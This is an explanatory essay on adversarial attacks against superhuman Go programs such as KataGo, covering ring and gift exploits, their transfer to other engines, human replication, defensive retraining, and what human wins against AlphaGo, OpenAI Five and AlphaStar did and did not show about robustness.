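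Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 handicap stones, which are extra stones that a weaker player can have on the board at the start of a Go game. Pelrine won games in which the program had three, five and nine of them. A professional with a nine-stone head start would be almost certain to beat any opponent, human or computer.

Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits per move, a setting at which even top professionals normally cannot win. The game against KataGo followed the same plan as the adversary's games. By move 36, Pelrine had placed the small inside group. By move 95, KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save the stones.

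A person who copies the shape must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game, and must complete the trap before the program defends. The program's mistakes leave the attacker some room for error. In the game with nine extra stones, Pelrine's encirclement had several gaps at move 141 that could easily have let KataGo survive, but KataGo did not use them and resigned at move 227.

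These wins also show that the adversary had found an idea that a person could understand and adapt to new positions, not just a fixed sequence of moves that confuses one network. Pelrine used it against a program whose network he could not inspect during the games.

### Other Go programs

Wang and colleagues tested the ring adversary against two other open-source programs without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs searched deeply enough to be superhuman. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

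These rates are low partly because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it was often wrong about the other programs' moves. But a novice should never win a game against either program, so even a few wins are good evidence that the weakness is not confined to KataGo.

Human players provided stronger evidence, because they could adapt the attack to different opponents. People have used it to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Fine Art, the Chinese program that Lee Sedol said still had a bug. Lee did not describe the bug precisely enough to tell whether it was the same problem.

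Transfer also reduces the access an attacker needs. They can develop an attack on an open-source program, then use it on a private one after playing few or no games against that program.

### Training KataGo on ring positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games in positions where a ring attack was already under way. This gave KataGo practice in situations that self-play rarely reaches by itself, and took little time from ordinary Go. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits per move.

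Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the new networks for another 1,155 GPU-days. The adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way. KataGo had learned to stop the attacks it had trained against, but had not learned to handle rings in general.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested whether more of this training, or a different kind of defence, would work better. They wanted a program that would not lose games through mistakes people easily avoid, and that an attacker could not reliably beat after a little training.

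By December 2023 KataGo had trained on ring positions for a year, and its developers had added new examples as online players found them. Even so, another ring adversary won 65% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

An adversary that started from an earlier stage of training learned a different method, which the researchers call the gift attack. It sets up a position where KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. KataGo can't recapture because that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

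Wu thinks KataGo has overgeneralized from normal games. The same shape appears fairly often in those games, but the moves come in a different order, so the rule against repetition doesn't matter. Wu found that changing this rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. Search corrects this mistake more easily than it corrects misjudged rings because the loss is only two or three moves away.

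KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training in February 2024. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero at 512 visits, and the ring adversary's had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. But Tseng and colleagues trained another ring adversary, which won 56% of its games against the May network even with 65,536 visits.

Pelrine found the defended program harder to exploit by hand. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' online collection of games, includes one that Pelrine won against the December 2023 network, but KataGo was playing without search. According to the accompanying notes, the method needs more precision as KataGo searches more, and people find it difficult to learn.

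### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had to collect positions for its training by hand. Tseng and colleagues automated the process by training an adversary and a defender in turn. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until KataGo's win rate stopped rising, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training, and the rest was ordinary self-play to preserve its skill at normal Go. The method resembles AlphaStar's use of exploiters, although here a single adversary trained against a single defender.

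KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against, winning over 95% of the games at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. The ninth and final adversary was trained against the finished defender, which received no further training. This adversary won 42% of its games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. All nine adversaries attacked rings, but the rings varied in size, location and the groups inside them. KataGo had to learn each variation, although a person who could defend against one would have little trouble with the others.

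Tseng and colleagues also tested the defence against an adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds, which they trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. It won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, comfortably more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. At 4,096 visits, the adversary won only 4%, and its progress had stalled. So the nine rounds gave KataGo some protection, at least when it searched deeply.

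Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them, so defending against a known attack takes relatively little computation. But a defender has to deal with every variation, because an attacker needs only one that still works.

### A different kind of network

The public programs known to be vulnerable to rings all used convolutional networks, and the private ones probably did too. These networks first detect patterns in small areas of the board, then combine them over many layers. Wu had suggested that they might learn a local method for judging whether a group was alive, which failed on large groups. If so, a network that could compare distant parts of the board directly might not have the problem.

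Tseng and colleagues tested this idea with a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into small patches and can relate any patch to any other. They trained it entirely through self-play, so it could not learn the weakness from older programs' games. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The original ring adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The writer gwern had suspected that convolutional networks caused the weakness, but accepted in the comments on *Beyond the Board* that this guess seemed to be wrong.

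This experiment is good evidence that convolution is not the cause, but weaker evidence that transformers can be attacked with little computing power. The transformer had received far less training than KataGo. The adversary, including its original training against KataGo, had used more than four times as much computing power as the transformer.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines both designs. According to Tseng and colleagues, it played better than a convolutional network of similar size and handled a set of ring positions better, but remained vulnerable. They think self-play itself is the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that works for the positions those games produce but fails badly on rings.

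These are the main results of the new attacks on the three defences:

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
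| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and different starting points. A low rate may mean only that the attack's training stalled. In the nine rounds, some adversaries did poorly against the KataGo version from their own round, but the final adversary later beat every version from those rounds.

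### The position in 2026

It is unclear whether the strongest Go programs of October 2026 are still vulnerable. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing networks with a larger design that month, but the researchers did not test them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, from December 2025, still cites the win rate of over 97% that Wang and colleagues measured against a 2022 network.

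There are reasons to expect some weakness to remain. KataGo's defences up to May 2024 stopped particular attacks, but each time a newly trained adversary found another ring that worked. A larger network trained in the same way could easily have the same gap. But the attacks did become harder to carry out, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training on positions with these rings might eventually make finding a new attack impractical.

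Tseng and colleagues suggest making the training more effective with methods that find varied attacks using less computation and methods that help a program learn a general lesson from a few examples. They also suggest training with a population of different strategies, as AlphaStar's league did, or letting the program keep learning while people attack it. Continued learning would remove the attacker's biggest advantage, which is that the program under attack never changes.

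Anyone with enough computing power could test the current networks by training an existing ring adversary against them. Training one against the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, and the adversary was still improving when the researchers stopped.

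## What human players and trained adversaries each reveal

People had very different opportunities to test these programs, which explains much of the difference in how convincing their wins are.

| Case | Access | Tries | Opponent | Skill needed | Repeated? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's wedge, 2016 | One formal match | 5 games | Probably frozen | World-class | No | AlphaGo misjudged a complicated fight |
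| One-on-one Dota 2 bot, 2017 | Open play at a tournament | Over 1,000 games | Retrained between professional matches | Modest for creep pulling, high for the razes | Yes, by many visitors | Plans and items missing from self-play |
| Ten-win method, 2019 | Open play online for 78 hours | 7,257 games by all teams | Frozen | Five skilled, well-organised players | Yes, by one team | Little practice against split-pushing and invisibility, plus scripted items |
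| MaNa's drops, 2019 | One live game | 1 game, after 5 against other agents | Frozen, but new to him | Professional | Only within the game | Probably a gap in the league's training |
| Attacks from nearby buildings, 2019 | Anonymous matchmaking | 18 of 90 games | Frozen, one agent per race | Top two leagues | Similar plans won 14 of 18 games | Poor scouting and defence |
| Ring attack on KataGo, 2022 | Unlimited, on a downloaded copy | 1.0 million training games | Frozen | A novice-level program, or a strong player who has studied it | Yes, in 97% of games | Rings are rare in self-play |

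Nobody repeated Lee's or MaNa's win in a second game, but people also made the fewest attempts to repeat those two wins, so the table is a poor guide to which program was the most robust.

### Why outsiders could not attack the three programs this way

Training an adversary takes far more games than DeepMind or OpenAI allowed. Wang and colleagues trained two adversaries against KataGo, and the passing adversary, which took less compute, needed 92,000 games. All the teams in the Arena together played about 8% as many. Challengers also could not see the outputs of OpenAI Five's network, which an adversary's search would need to predict OpenAI Five's moves.

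DeepMind didn't release AlphaGo or AlphaStar's trained agents, so anyone who wanted to attack them would have had to build a copy first. Timbers and colleagues attacked a copy of AlphaZero, but Wang and colleagues describe that copy as proprietary too.

### How people and algorithms search

A person starts with an idea about why a plan might work. The visitors who pulled creeps in 2017 knew that a tower falls if nothing defends it, so they could aim for that from the first minute. An algorithm that explores by trial and error would have to lead the creeps away for several minutes before gaining any benefit. People can also tell one another what worked, so they don't all have to start from the beginning.

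People mostly try plans that make sense to them, and the ring attack looks hopeless for most of the game. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary began to set up its small inner group at move 20 and started to surround KataGo's stones at move 74. KataGo could still have saved them until move 189. A Go player who tried this out of curiosity would probably have given up long before the capture.

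The adversary could find the plan without any prior evidence that it would work, because it could try huge numbers of bad plans and keep whatever won. It trained on a million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 270 years.

People had already found other weaknesses in Go programs, and Wang and colleagues list several with help from KataGo's developer. One involves ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and each side has only one useful move at every step. A ladder can last for dozens of moves, and its outcome depends on stones on the far side of the board. Programs often misjudge whether the group will escape, so KataGo's developer added a separate routine to work it out. Programs also occasionally lose to mirror Go, in which a player copies the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board.

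Beginners learn about ladders early, and mirror Go is an old trick, so people had good reason to test Go programs on both. Rings seldom appear in normal games. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weakness with rings before their adversary did.

### How Pelrine's games combined the two

Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, inspired the project by constructing a position in which Black could always win by connecting its separate groups whenever White threatened to cut them apart. When KataGo played against itself from this position, it lost 40% of the games as Black. This showed that KataGo could fail at a problem that people find simple, but the position would never arise in a real game. The adversary found a weakness that an opponent could exploit starting from an empty board.

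Kellin Pelrine then worked out the purpose of the adversary's moves from its game records. Understanding their purpose made the method more flexible, because the adversary does not always capture the ring when it can. Wang and colleagues examined ten of the adversary's losses. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let KataGo save the stones. Sometimes its search had wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend, so it delayed the capture. A person who knows that the capture wins the game would take the stones. Pelrine also did not rely on predictions of KataGo's moves. Relying on them had limited the adversary against other programs.

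The passing attack also took almost no skill to use once people understood it, although discovering such an exploit can take tens of thousands of games. The researchers wrote several simple scripts inspired by the trained adversary. One placed stones at random around the edge of the board and passed whenever that would win. Playing White, it won 45% of its games when KataGo played without search, but it did badly once KataGo searched even a little.

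### Why a high win rate says little about the worst case

AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games. If its true loss rate was r and the games were independent, the chance of this result was (1 − r)^60. That chance falls to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

At 95% confidence, the streak therefore rules out a loss rate above about 5% against opponents who play as those professionals did. It does not measure how often Master would lose to someone who had studied it and was looking for a weakness.

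Even a very large number of games leaves this problem, because an overall loss rate is an average over the plans that opponents happen to use:

L = p₁l₁ + p₂l₂ + …

Here L is the overall loss rate, p₁ is the share of games in which opponents use the first plan, and l₁ is the program's loss rate against that plan. No term can be negative, so the loss rate against any one plan can be as high as L divided by that plan's share of games, up to 100%.

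OpenAI Five lost 0.58% of its Arena games, so a plan that opponents used in a tenth of the games could have won at most 5.8% of the time. But a plan that they used in 0.5% of the games could have won every time and still been consistent with that loss rate. The ten-game winning streak made up 0.14% of the games.

More opponents help when some of them already know a good plan. Suppose one team in a thousand would try a particular winning plan. Sixty teams chosen at random would have a 6% chance of including one that would try it, while the Arena's 3,193 teams would have a 96% chance. But if nobody has thought of the plan, more games of the usual kind won't reveal it.

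### Human tests in 2025 and 2026

Some recent tests gave strong players a better chance to look for weaknesses. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) tested Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. They invited Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, to play 20 games over three weeks. They told him the program would not adapt to him, gave him time to prepare between games, and paid him extra for each win or draw. He won one game, drew four and lost 15.

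Niemeijer's games were a much better search for an exploit than Lee's match, because he played four times as many and knew that a method that worked once could work again. But 20 games is a small sample. Even if the games had been independent, one win would be compatible with a true win rate of up to about 22%. Sokota and colleagues point out that they were not independent, because he was adapting as he played.

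*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports a similar test in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. The top human player could study the first ten games overnight before playing ten more, but won only four of the 20.

The longest of these tests used Generals.io, an online war game with a hidden map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*) put one frozen version of their program on the public ladder for two months, where it won 946 of 1,147 rated games. Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as its best player ever, played it 256 times, including a few games after the two months, and won 67.

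If Mithraaaa had found a reliable exploit early, 67 wins would be surprisingly few. But the total doesn't show whether the wins became more frequent with practice, and a ladder player may care more about winning the next game than about devoting fifty games to an experiment.

These three results are good evidence that a strong player won't always find an exploit, even with a fixed opponent and many games. They are weaker evidence that no exploit exists, since people missed KataGo's weakness with rings of stones through years of ordinary use. A trained adversary would be a useful second test of each program.

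*VGC-Bench* (2025) tested competitive Pokémon agents against both trained exploiters and human players. After 3 million training steps, the exploiters won about 100% of their games against all four agents. The best agent beat an intermediate human player in all five matches, won two of five against an advanced player, and won some matches against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. Strong players could still adapt and beat it after enough games in a row.

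Both tests showed that these agents had serious weaknesses. This is less surprising than the KataGo result because an advanced player could already win most matches. But the agent would have looked stronger in an expert's first few matches, before the expert had learned how it played.

### Rerun and the difference between strength and an exploit

A program can also lose nearly every game to one opponent without having a narrow weakness. After the Arena closed, OpenAI trained Rerun from scratch with OpenAI Five's final code and settings. Berner and colleagues wanted to know how much time they had saved by modifying OpenAI Five during development instead of restarting it after every change. Rerun won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five.

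A best response to OpenAI Five must do at least as well as Rerun, so OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. This lower bound is twice the estimate from the ten-win team's streak.

But we learn much less from Rerun's results about what OpenAI Five handled badly. Rerun won because it was a better player. It trained through self-play, not by looking for mistakes in one fixed opponent, and Berner and colleagues report that it was still improving when they stopped. A human team would have to become better at Dota in general to copy its success, while the ten-win method could in principle help a team that would normally lose.

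Training compute does not separate the two cases either. Training Rerun took about 20% of the computing power used for OpenAI Five, and training the ring adversary took 14% of that used for KataGo. Wang and colleagues note that a more efficient training method might produce a stronger player than KataGo with a fraction of the compute, and say they would hesitate to call that an attack. The ring adversary meets their test for an exploit because it loses to amateurs whom KataGo would beat. Rerun probably would not meet it, because it appears to have been stronger than OpenAI Five all round.

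Rerun may also have shared some of OpenAI Five's weaknesses. It used the same final code, so scripts presumably still bought its items, and its network would have lacked the same information about the game. Even with a 98% win rate against OpenAI Five, it could still have lost to the ten-win team.

### Early warnings or unfinished systems

The human wins may have foreshadowed the KataGo result. On this view, self-play leaves agents weak in situations that their copies rarely reach, and people had found a few of these weaknesses before anyone searched for them systematically. The opposing view is that AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were unfinished and lost because of ordinary faults that more work would have fixed.

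The second reading explains many of the individual failures. OpenAI Five had scripts that its developers wanted to replace, and the AlphaStar agent that lost to MaNa had trained for only a week. KataGo, a later and stronger program than the AlphaGo that Lee played, would have kept AlphaGo's lead after Lee's wedge.

Training removed many crude weaknesses from KataGo too. Wang and colleagues tested a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training. Without search, it lost every game to a script that placed stones at random and passed when passing would win. The script won fewer than half its games against the final network.

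Outsiders played far too few games against AlphaGo to show that it had no exploitable flaws. Even so, in a 2019 forum thread that gwern started on the day of the OG match, one member wrote that finding flaws in AlphaGo had "proved impossible" and suggested that its tree search was the reason. That explanation was only partly right, because deeper search helped KataGo against the ring adversary, but the adversary could still beat it.

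There was also a theoretical reason to expect such weaknesses to disappear. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and others (2020) that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, meaning that stronger players beat weaker ones more reliably. The ring adversary is a clear counterexample to the idea that this holds for every opponent, because if it did, a superhuman program would not lose to a novice.

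The weakness with rings doesn't seem to be left over from early training, either. The adversary that beat KataGo's final network also did well against the network from a quarter of the way through training, but did badly against a much earlier and weaker one. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that different stages of training have their own weaknesses. The comparison isn't perfect, because the adversary had long since stopped training against the early network. But if more training only removed weaknesses, the least trained network should have been the easiest to beat.

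AlphaZero had learned to evaluate DeepMind's set of known delusions correctly, but the adversary that Timbers and colleagues trained still beat a copy of it in most games.

Many of the particular faults therefore did arise because the systems were unfinished, but a finished program could still have serious ones. The human wins did foreshadow the general cause, though they gave little hint of how bad the problem could be. Lee's single win did not suggest that a novice-level program could beat a superhuman one almost every time. Creep pulling came closer to suggesting this, but the bot that players beat with it played a much simpler game and had lost to a professional the same week.

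We also can't tell from KataGo's failure how a more fully trained OpenAI Five or AlphaStar would have done. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and suggest testing the attack on strong programs in other games.
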